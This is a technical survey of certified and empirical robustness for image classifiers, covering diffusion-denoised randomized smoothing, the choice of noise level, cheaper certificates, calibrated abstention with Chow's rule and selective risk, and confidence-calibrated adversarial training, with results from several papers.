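This method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 to 71.1%, with clean accuracy of 82.8%. Part of the improvement comes from training the denoiser on a wide range of noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier labeled 60.1% of the denoised images correctly when the denoiser was trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

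Image generators usually remove noise over many steps, but here a single step works better than the standard process, which adds a little new noise at each step and introduces details that weren't in the original image. A newer sampler that adds no noise did better still, raising accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 50.8% to 54.0% with one classifier and from 35.8% to 53.8% with a weaker one. However, it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image, which takes a lot of compute when every certificate needs thousands of votes.

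Smoothing lowers clean accuracy even with denoising. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 97.9% without smoothing to 88.1% at σ = 0.25, 77.0% at σ = 0.5 and 49.5% at σ = 1.0. Heavy noise leaves little of the original image, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model fills the gaps with features of another class.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) examined these failures in a similar system at σ = 1.0. No class won more than half the votes on 43.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, and a wrong class won more than half on another 7.6%. So the system mostly fails by abstaining, which is safer than giving a wrong answer but leaves the user with no answer.

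Denoised images also differ slightly from the photographs the classifier was trained on. When Carlini's group fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, accuracy at σ = 0.25 rose from 88.1% to 91.2%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses adversarial training to find the denoised images hardest for the classifier, which raises certified accuracy significantly.

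### The price of a larger radius

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured diffusion denoising on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table shows certified accuracy at several l2 radii. At radius 0, a certificate of any size counts, and an abstention counts as an error.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
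| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 28.58% | 11.22% | 0.00% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 19.34% | 10.30% | 4.89% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.80. The base model may well be robust at a radius of 1.0 on some images, but 10,000 votes are too few to certify that.

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers accuracy at radius 0 by almost 39 points. At radius 1.0, σ = 1.0 certifies 19% of images, while σ = 0.5 certifies 29%. Heavy noise is therefore worth using only at radii that lighter noise can't certify. So an operator has to decide in advance how large an attack to defend against, and the choice affects every image, including those that nobody attacks.

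### Other norms

Gaussian noise gives certificates in l2, while most adversarial training results are reported in l-infinity. On CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every l-infinity change of 8/255. At a radius of 1.75, the σ = 1.0 model in Sun's comparison certified 7.32% of images, and the best method certified 8.83%. The best adversarially trained model, by comparison, has about 75% robust accuracy.

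These figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from an attack and the other from a proof, and the proof also covers many changes outside the l-infinity budget. For example, an l2 radius of 1.74 is enough to switch three colour values from zero to full brightness. Still, this method proves robustness at 8/255 for fewer than one image in ten.

Converting an l2 guarantee into an l-infinity one gets harder as images grow, because covering an l-infinity budget of ε on an image of n values takes an l2 radius of ε√n. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, a budget of 4/255 takes a radius of 6.1. Even if all 10,000 votes agreed, certifying that radius would require noise with σ of about 1.9, nearly twice the heaviest in common use.

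Cohen and colleagues proved that a certificate based only on Gaussian noise and vote shares covers exactly the changes within an l2 ball of radius R. The largest l-infinity budget that fits inside that ball is R/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions, so a better proof can't remove the factor of √n for this kind of certificate.

Larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and the noise partly averages out. At best, this offsets the √n in the conversion. If an image with four times as many pixels in each direction tolerates four times the noise, both R and √n grow by a factor of four, and the certified l-infinity budget stays the same.

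Cohen's group suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms. Researchers have since extended smoothing to other norms, although *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) identifies high input dimension as an obstacle for some of them. The l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, is easier. The l2 length of a change never exceeds its l1 length, so an l2 certificate covers the same radius in l1.

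### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images stay recognisable under heavy noise and others don't, which is a reason to choose σ separately for each image. But the theorem compares votes at two inputs under the same noise, so the certificate no longer applies if an attacker can move the image to a place where the system picks a different σ.

Jeong and Shin's Multiscale method tries several noise levels, from heaviest to lightest. It returns the first class to win more than half the votes at a level, and abstains if no class does so at any level. Certifying an answer from a lighter level also requires showing that an attacker can't make a different class win a majority at a heavier level. The certificate therefore uses upper bounds on the votes for other classes at all the heavier levels.

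They also trained the denoiser further so that its outputs vary when it can't recover the image. The search stops too early if the denoiser confidently turns a noisy cat into a dog, but it can continue to a lighter noise level if the outputs are a mixture of animals. On ImageNet, using three noise levels and the retrained denoiser raised accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% at radius 0 and from 12.6% to 14.1% at radius 2.0, compared with σ = 1.0 alone.

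Sun's group object that Multiscale picks the heaviest noise level that yields a certificate, even though a lighter level may give a larger radius. Suppose the correct class has a true probability of 52% at σ = 1.0 and 99% at σ = 0.25. The radius is 0.05 at σ = 1.0 and 0.58 at σ = 0.25, but Multiscale would stop at σ = 1.0.

Dual Randomized Smoothing uses a second network to predict the best σ. It relies on a theorem that a certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant throughout the certified region. To prove that σ is constant there, the method smooths the second network as well.

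1. The second network votes on the noise level for the image, using noisy copies with σ = 1.0. This gives a choice of σ and a radius within which that choice can't change.
2. The classifier votes on the label, using the chosen σ. This gives a label and a radius of its own.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

Giving each stage half the allowed failure probability barely reduces the certified radius, which fell from 0.8277 to 0.8267 in one example with 100,000 copies. To create training examples for the second network, Sun's group measured the certified radius of each training image at every noise level σ. A wrong choice of σ can do no harm or greatly reduce the radius, so they weighted the training labels by the radius at each level.

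The table compares both methods with a fixed noise level on CIFAR-10. All the figures come from Sun and colleagues.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, no further training | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Multiscale | 76.51% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 7.91% | 5.31% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 6.65% |

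Sun's group reports relative improvements over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, or about six percentage points each. At radius 0, their method is six points worse. One likely reason is that it needs two successful votes, the first under heavy noise, while Multiscale can fall back on lighter noise when a vote under heavy noise fails.

Fixed noise of 0.5, in the first row, beats Dual Randomized Smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even though the fixed-noise classifier had no further training. On ImageNet, it also wins at every radius tested up to 1.5. Varying the noise lets one system also certify larger radii, which fixed noise of 0.5 can't do at all. For a user who only cares about small changes, a single well-chosen σ is still the better option.

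Choosing the noise also takes time. With 10,000 copies on a modern graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 14.07 seconds with fixed noise, 20.21 seconds on average with Multiscale and 22.58 seconds with Dual Randomized Smoothing. Multiscale takes about 42 seconds when it has to try all three noise levels. On ImageNet, measuring the training images for the second network took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

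### Cheaper certificates

Smoothing requires heavy computation for every certificate, whereas adversarial training adds computation only during training. Much of the work in 2026 is on reducing the computation per certificate. Each method below does this by changing what the certificate guarantees or what it relies on.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the noisy runs with a calculation. They run the base model once on the clean image and use its derivatives to estimate how noise would change its scores. This gives an approximate probability distribution over the classes, from which they can draw thousands of votes with very little computation. The base model doesn't need to be trained with noise. The method reduced the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and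 made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

They also give a theoretical justification for the certificates. But the original theorem needs a lower bound on the base model's true vote share under noise, and here the confidence bound comes from votes drawn from an approximation. The bound accounts for chance in those draws but not for any error in the approximation, which treats the network as nearly linear around the image. That assumption is most plausible for small noise, but smoothing uses large noise.

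In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that needs little computation, such as whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy of an image exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of clean, unlabelled images similar to those the system will receive. This gives a weaker but still proven guarantee that, on average, at most a chosen share of future images will pass the test after an attack has changed the model's answer. The technique is related to conformal prediction.

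With that share set to 5%, the researchers tested an ImageNet model at a radius of 0.14. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images, using 2,000 runs of the model per image. The faster test approved 56.1% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them used to choose the label. Using the full certificate only for images that the faster test rejected raised the proportion of images passing either check to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

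An average guarantee is weaker against an attacker who can choose which images to attack. As Zargarbashi and colleagues state, it doesn't apply to any particular image or class. If the 5% of failures were concentrated in one class, an attacker who used only images from that class could succeed much more than 5% of the time. The radius is also small compared with the usual l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

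Another change, discarding noisy copies on which the base model is unsure, makes the remaining votes look more decisive but can invalidate the certificate, as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten copies, and 90% of the rest vote for one class. Only 9% of all the copies both passed the filter and voted for that class. The theorem limits how fast that 9% can change as the input moves, but not how fast the 90% can change, because the number of discarded copies changes too.

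In their example, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the base model is confident only below −1, where it answers 0, and above 1, where it answers 1. At an input of −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the votes left after filtering. For that share, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the problem is symmetric around zero, so the answer changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes the problem. At −0.1, 18.4% of all copies pass the filter and are classified as class 0, and 13.6% pass and are classified as class 1. The formula then gives a radius of (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, which is exactly right. This correction needs no extra runs of the model. The procedure abstains if the two shares are too close. Khilji's group also tested a confidence filter released by other researchers and found inputs whose label changed inside the radius given by the uncorrected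 formula.

### Stable answers and correct answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the way researchers present certificates. A certificate shows that the answer won't change within a certain distance of the input, but not that the answer is correct or that nobody has already attacked the input. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat deep into the region that the model labels "dog", it can receive a certificate for "dog".

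Their extreme example is a nearly useless classifier that gives the same answer everywhere with a vote share of 75%, and so certifies every input with a radius of 0.67σ. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing which region around an input contains no adversarial examples and isn't worth searching. They recommend giving certificates only to trusted users, and worry that the word "guaranteed" may lead operators to neglect other security measures.

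Certified accuracy counts only correct answers on a labelled test set, so a constant classifier gets no credit for wrong answers, however robust they are. But inputs in deployment have no labels, and an operator can't tell from the radius alone whether a particular answer is right.

Zargarbashi and colleagues give a better reply to the objection about attacked inputs. The operator certifies the image that arrives, whether or not someone has changed it. Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most 0.5, and the received image has a certified radius of 0.6. The original image is within 0.5 of the received one, so it is inside the certified region and has the same answer. The operator doesn't know whether an attack took place, but does know that it didn't change the answer. Cullen's group concede that answers stay constant if the attacker is limited in this way.

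Under that limit, a certified wrong answer means the smoothed classifier was already wrong about the original image, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. In the cat example, the attacker must have exceeded the budget or started with a cat that the model already classified as a dog. The reply is a good defence of the theorem, but it doesn't justify calling a certified system secure against attackers in general, because a real attacker may not keep to the limit.

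Using certificates this way also has a drawback that doesn't appear in the usual accuracy tables. An attack of length 0.5 can reduce an image's radius by up to 0.5, so an image must start with a radius of 1.0 to be guaranteed a radius of 0.5 when it arrives. In Sun's measurements with fixed noise of 0.5, 49.46% of CIFAR-10 images were classified correctly with a radius of at least 0.5, but only 28.58% with a radius of at least 1.0. An attacker may be able to push images with radii between 0.5 and 1.0 below the required radius, and an operator who insists on a certificate would then have to reject them, although the model still classifies them correctly.

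## Calibrated abstention and its cost on ordinary inputs

Calibrated abstention estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, which a certificate's radius doesn't show, and lets the model decline to answer when that chance is too high. It usually needs no retraining and almost no extra computation. Its main drawback on ordinary inputs is that the model withholds some correct answers.

A selective classifier is a model that may abstain. It has a predictor that picks a label, a confidence score that should be higher when the label is more likely to be right, and a threshold. It returns the label if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains, which often means passing the input to a person. The usual score is the probability the model gives the label it picked. A network computes this probability from its raw outputs, called logits, with the softmax function, which exponentiates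 each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

### Chow's rule

Chow worked out the best threshold for known costs in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering with it has an expected cost of 1 − p, while abstaining always costs c. Answering is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, or

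p ≥ 1 − c

If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter beyond that, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

The value of c is often hard to determine, for example when a self-driving car abstains by handing control back to its driver. An operator can instead set a maximum error rate, or a minimum share of inputs that the model must answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all these goals lead to the same strategy of answering the inputs with the lowest chance of error, up to a threshold that depends on the goal.

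Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Counting the lost answers

Suppose a model would classify 900 of 1,000 clean inputs correctly if it had to answer them all. With a threshold, it declines to answer 150, including 60 it would have classified correctly.

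| | Would be right | Would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 840 | 10 | 850 |
| Declined | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Three measures describe the result:

- Coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers, is 850 in 1,000, or 85%.
- Selective risk, the error rate among the answered inputs, is 10 in 850, or about 1.2%.
- The false abstention rate, the share of would-be correct answers that the model withholds, is 60 in 900, or 6.7%.

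Selective risk leaves out declined inputs, so a report that gave only this figure would show the error rate falling from 10% to 1.2% but not the drop in correct answers from 900 to 840. A model that answered one easy input correctly and declined the other 999 would have a selective risk of zero.

Published results can mislead in the same way. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let a language model abandon olympiad mathematics problems partway through. Accuracy on the problems it finished rose from 43% to 91%, but it abstained on 90% of all problems, so it solved about 9 in 100 instead of 43. The method also saves computation, which may justify the loss.

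Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on Chow's costs. If an error costs 1 and a declined input costs c, answering everything in the example costs 100, while using the threshold costs 10 + 150c. The threshold costs less if c is below 0.6. If a person can check a declined input for a tenth of the cost of an error, the total falls from 100 to 25.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Calibration is different from good ranking, which means that correct answers tend to have higher scores than errors, whatever the scores are.

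Suppose a model reports 99% confidence on one group of inputs and is right on 90% of them, and reports 95% on another group and is right on 60%. It is overconfident on both groups, but a threshold of 97% would make it abstain on only the less accurate group. A model that reports 90% on every input and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its correct answers from its errors.

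A threshold chosen on labelled data therefore needs only a good ranking, but calibration matters when the threshold is calculated from costs. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule would accept both groups from the overconfident model, including the one where 40% of the answers are wrong.

Ranking also determines how many correct answers the model loses. If the model in the table had declined 150 inputs at random, it would have lost about 135 correct answers and its error rate would have stayed at 10%. A perfect ranking would put all 100 errors at the bottom, so the model could decline only those and lose no correct answers. Even with a perfect ranking, false abstention occurs once coverage drops below clean accuracy. At 85% coverage, the model would have to decline 50 correct answers as well as the 100 errors.

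A highly accurate classifier can still rank its answers poorly by confidence. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, examined 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer could reach a 2% error rate by answering only 61.9% of images. EfficientNet-V2-XL, another highly accurate network, couldn't get below 5% at any coverage, and at low coverage its error rate rose as it answered fewer images, because its most confident answers included too many mistakes.

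Cattelan and Silva repaired the confidence score without retraining the model. They subtracted the mean from each image's logits, divided them by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest result as the score. EfficientNet-V2-XL could then answer 55.3% of images with a 2% error rate on those answers. After such repairs, a classifier's performance with abstention depended almost entirely on its accuracy.

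### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making it more confident. Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

Here zⱼ is the logit for class j. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 87% when T is 1 and 67% when T is 2. The developer picks the T that makes the correct labels of held-out examples most probable. Changing T doesn't change the model's answers, so its clean accuracy stays the same.

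With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the ranking either, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, but with more classes it can. Suppose one image has a single class close to the top one, 2 logits below it, and another image has 99 classes that are each 7 logits below the top. At T = 1, the second image has the higher confidence, 92% against 88%. At T = 2, its confidence falls to 25%, because the 99 lower classes together take much more of the probability, while the first image's confidence falls only to 73%.

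In practice, temperature scaling has little effect on ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far three networks fell short of a perfect ranking on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling made the networks much better calibrated but left the shortfall nearly unchanged. Some other calibration methods make the ranking worse. For example, histogram binning gives the same new score to all inputs whose original scores fall in the same range, so a threshold can no longer separate them.

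### Setting the threshold

An operator sets the threshold on held-out data. For a target coverage of 85%, the threshold is the 15th percentile of the held-out scores, which can be computed without labels. To limit false abstention, the operator uses only the scores of inputs that the model classifies correctly. With 900 such inputs and a 5% limit, the threshold goes just above the 45th-lowest score. This caps the number of correct answers lost, but the error rate could still be too high.

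A threshold that meets a target error rate on a small sample may miss it on new inputs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a procedure for choosing a threshold that accounts for this.

1. Sort the held-out inputs by confidence, and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the inputs at or above the threshold and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the rate at which so few errors would occur only with a small probability, such as 0.001.
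4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time.

In the worked example, 10 errors in 850 answers is an observed error rate of 1.2%, but the upper bound for a single threshold is 2.8%. Because the procedure tries about ten thresholds on the 1,000 inputs, it divides the 0.001 among them, which raises the bound to 3.2%. With ten times as much held-out data and the same error rate, the bound would fall to about 1.7%.

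Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the procedure to a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% clean accuracy. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Target error | Coverage | Measured error | Correct answers, of all images | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 91.3% | about 2% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 89.6% | about 4% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 87.3% | about 7% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 83.4% | about 11% |
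| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 77.8% | about 17% |

Every measured error rate was below its target, but the guarantees look too tight. For the 1% target, the model made about 31 errors in 3,911 answers on the held-out data. The procedure's formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts, but the paper reports 0.99%.

Abstention withholds far more correct answers on harder tasks. A ResNet-50 network had to decline 74% of ImageNet images to meet a 2% error target. Without a strict target, it classified at least 72.6% of all images correctly, so meeting the target meant withholding at least about 65% of its correct answers. There is also a theoretical reason to avoid very low error targets. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved that some data distributions force a linear classifier to reject every input if it must be certain of making no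 errors, even when a perfect linear classifier exists.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) cites evidence that abstention can improve overall accuracy and still harm some demographic groups. Averages can hide this harm, but an operator can check for it by measuring coverage, selective risk and false abstention separately for each group.

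### Better confidence scores

A better ranking lets the model withhold fewer correct answers at the same error rate. Rabanser and Papernot got the largest improvement by averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, which takes five times as much computation for both training and prediction.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, improve the score without retraining the classifier. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. By the lemma, the best score is the likelihood ratio

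s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c describes how inputs that the classifier gets right are distributed, and p_w does the same for inputs it gets wrong. For any chosen rate of false abstention, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest errors. By Bayes' rule, the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the true probability of being correct, so it agrees with Chow's rule. The difficulty is estimating it.

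One of their methods measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from the nearest training examples that the classifier got right, and compares this with the distance to the nearest ones it got wrong. An input close to misclassified examples gets a low score. Another score, from earlier work, is the gap between the two largest logits. Temperature scaling can't change the order of these gaps, because it divides them all by the same number.

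Heng and Soh compared the scores by selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. For a CLIP model, which classifies images by matching them to text, the average on ImageNet was 9.1% with the usual softmax probability, 4.8% with the logit gap, 4.6% with the nearest-neighbour score and 4.0% with the last two combined. The logit gap alone, which needs no stored examples, gave most of the improvement. On Amazon product reviews, the best combination lowered the average only from 12.2% to 11.9%.

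### When the inputs change

Every abstention threshold is set on held-out data, called calibration data, on the assumption that future inputs will resemble it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires both to come from the same distribution, and Guo and colleagues make the same assumption for temperature scaling. This assumption can fail even without an attacker, for instance when the weather changes or a hospital buys a new scanner.

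A change in the mix of inputs is enough to lower coverage and raise selective risk, even if the model handles each kind of input exactly as before. Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the worked example are 800 daytime photographs, of which the model answers 760, all correctly, and 200 night photographs, of which it answers 90, 10 of them incorrectly. If night photographs later make up half of the inputs, the model will answer 475 daytime and 225 night photographs out of every 1,000, with 25 errors. Coverage falls from 85% to 70%, and selective risk triples from 1.2% to 3.6%.

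New kinds of input can also change the confidence scores. If confidence falls along with accuracy, the model abstains more often and coverage drops, but if confidence stays high, coverage stays high too and the model makes more errors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under such shifts. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective classifiers fell further short of a perfect ranking as corruptions of CIFAR-10 images became more severe. Part of this may be due to the larger number of errors, since a ranking of the same quality then lets more of them through.

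Heng and Soh's results support this reading. They tested EVA, a strong ImageNet classifier, on ordinary photographs and then on a mixture of photographs and sketches. With their best score, average selective risk rose from 2.3% to 5.5%, but ranking quality worsened only from 0.155 to 0.172, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than abstaining at random. The mixture may make the score look better than it is, because sketches are harder as a group and so easier to rank below photographs. Still, a ranking can apparently remain useful after a shift that makes the old threshold unsafe. In that case, the operator could use new labelled data to reset the threshold without changing the model.

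The operator first has to notice the shift. Coverage is easy to monitor because it needs no labels, so a sudden drop is a useful warning. Confident errors may rise without changing coverage, and detecting that requires checking a sample of the answers. Attacked inputs also break the assumption, and an attacker can choose them to receive high confidence.

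## Whether abstention holds up against an attacker

An attacker can defeat a confidence threshold in two ways. They can change the input so that the model gives a wrong answer with enough confidence to pass the threshold. They can also lower the model's confidence in a right answer until it abstains, which causes no mistake but denies the user an answer.

Raising the threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted but easier to force an abstention. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, a margin of 2.94 gives the correct class a probability of 95%. With a threshold of 80%, the attacker has to lower the margin by 1.56 to force an abstention and by 4.33 to get a wrong answer accepted. With a threshold of 90%, the figures are 0.75 and 5.14. Changing the label takes a drop of 2.94 at either threshold, so forcing an abstention always takes a smaller change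 than causing an error.

A confidence threshold gives a standard model almost no protection against an attacker. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) set the threshold for a standard CIFAR-10 network so that it rejected at most 1% of the clean images the network classified correctly. Under l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the error rate among the answers that passed the threshold was 100%.

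### Attacks aimed at confidence

Standard PGD searches for changes that lower the probability of the correct class, which makes it a poor test of a confidence threshold. Suppose a model has ten classes, and one change to an image gives the correct class 1% and each of the others 11%. Another change gives the correct class 9% and a single wrong class 91%. PGD would favor the first change because it leaves the correct class with a lower probability, but the model would reject that image for low confidence and accept the other.

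Stutz and his co-authors therefore attack the quantity that matters, the highest probability of any wrong class:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x + δ) ]

An attacker who wants to force an abstention does the opposite, looking for an input change that lowers the model's highest class probability as far as possible, whichever class that is. A full evaluation needs both attacks, because a model can withstand one and fail under the other.

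### When a rejection counts as a failure

Robust error normally counts every abstention as a mistake. Researchers usually score models with a reject option by the more lenient definition from Tramèr's reduction, which counts an image as a failure if the model rejects or mislabels the unmodified version, or mislabels any altered version within the budget. Rejecting an altered image does not count as a failure, however small the change, so a model that answered correctly on the exact test images and rejected everything else would have no errors.

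Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argue that it is too lenient to let a model reject any altered input without penalty. If a self-driving car rejects a barely altered speed-limit sign that it could have read, a person may have to take over. They propose a rejection penalty that is 1 for an unmodified image and never rises as the change gets larger. A step penalty stays at 1 for changes up to a chosen fraction of ε, the largest change the attacker is allowed, and is zero beyond that. A ramp penalty falls gradually, as (1 − r/ε)ᵗ for a change of size r and a chosen exponent t.

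Because the right penalty for rejecting an image depends on the application, they recommend reporting a curve that shows the failure rate for each fraction α between 0 and 1. An image counts as a failure if the model rejects it after some change of up to αε, or mislabels it after some change of up to ε. With a budget of 8/255 and α = 0.25, the model must answer correctly after any change of up to 2/255, and may either answer correctly or reject after larger changes within the budget. Setting α to 0 gives the lenient definition, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust error. The curve can be used to calculate the expected loss under any rejection penalty that falls from 1 to 0 as the change grows from zero to ε.

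The objection to this scheme is that a rejection inconveniences the user equally whether the change was large or small. Chen's group justify treating the two cases differently because a model can often classify a slightly altered image correctly, while rejection may be the best available response to a heavily altered one. Whether a rejection is a failure also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a forged document accepted fails if the model rejects it, but one who wants to stop a vehicle succeeds if the model rejects its input.

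### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to be highly confident in the correct class everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues suspected that this is why it fails just outside the budget. A network can't stay highly confident in one class at every distance from the original image, because images of other classes lie further out. Low confidence is easier to extend, so their method, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original.

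Each training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images, and leave half of them unmodified.
2. For each of the others, use PGD to find the change within the budget that gives a wrong class the highest probability.
3. Measure the size of that change, and compute λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ.
4. Replace the image's label with a mixture of λ parts the correct label and 1 − λ parts a uniform distribution over all the classes.
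5. Update the weights using the ordinary labels for the clean images and the mixed labels for the attacked ones.

When the change uses the whole budget, λ is 0 and the target is uniform. Stutz's group set ρ to 10, so the target for the correct class falls quickly as the change grows. With ten classes, it is 64% when the change uses 5% of the budget, 41% when it uses 10%, and barely above 10% when it uses half.

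The threshold was set after training, using 1,000 held-out clean images, to limit false abstention to 1%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6. Because setting it requires only clean images, the operator doesn't need to know what attack to expect.

### A two-point example

Stutz and colleagues give a small problem where ordinary adversarial training must lose accuracy but CCAT need not. Every input is either 0, which always belongs to class 2, or ε, which always belongs to class 1. The share of inputs at 0 is p₀ = 0.3. A classifier can label every clean input correctly, but the attacker can change either input into the other.

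Ordinary adversarial training uses the loss at the worse of the two points for each input. The classifier minimizes this loss by predicting the class shares at both points, 70% for class 1 and 30% for class 2. It therefore answers "class 1" everywhere and gets 30% of clean inputs wrong. Training on half clean and half attacked inputs gives the same result.

With CCAT, the training examples at 0 are of two kinds. Clean ones have a weight of 0.3 and the label "class 2". Attacked ones, moved there from ε, have a weight of 0.7 and a mixed label that gives class 1 a share of (1 + λ)/2 and class 2 the rest. If λ at the full budget is 0, class 2 receives 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 of the weight and class 1 receives 0.35, so the classifier answers correctly. In general, class 2 wins at 0 if

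0.3 > 0.7 × λ(ε)

which means λ(ε) must be below 0.43. The classifier is then also right at ε, so it makes no errors on clean inputs.

The calculation establishes only accuracy, although Stutz's group present this as a case where their method achieves both accuracy and robustness. With λ(ε) = 0, the model gives class 2 a probability of 65% at 0 and class 1 a probability of 85% at ε. Any threshold that accepts clean inputs at 0 therefore also accepts an input that an attacker has moved from 0 to ε, which the model labels "class 1". No classifier could do better here, because the moved input is identical to a genuine input at ε.

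### Measured results and a later re-evaluation

The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, with the threshold applied in every row but the first. Under attack, the error rate is the number of images for which an attack got a wrong answer accepted, divided by the number for which it got any answer accepted. The adversarially trained model was also trained on half clean and half attacked images. For both robust models, the training attacks were all l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.03.

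| Test | Standard model | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no threshold | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| l-infinity, 0.03 | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| l-infinity, 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| l2, 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| l1, 24 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| At most 10 values changed | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Common corruptions | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.5% |

CCAT kept most of the standard model's clean accuracy. It did slightly worse than adversarial training on the attack used in training, except on SVHN, where its error rate was 39.1% and adversarial training's was 56.0%. It did much better on attacks in other norms. Under l2 attacks on SVHN, its error rate was 29.0%, compared with 99.4% for adversarial training.

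All of this protection depends on the threshold. Without it, a similar attack with the same perturbation budget as in training raised CCAT's error rate on CIFAR-10 to about 95%, compared with 61% for adversarial training.

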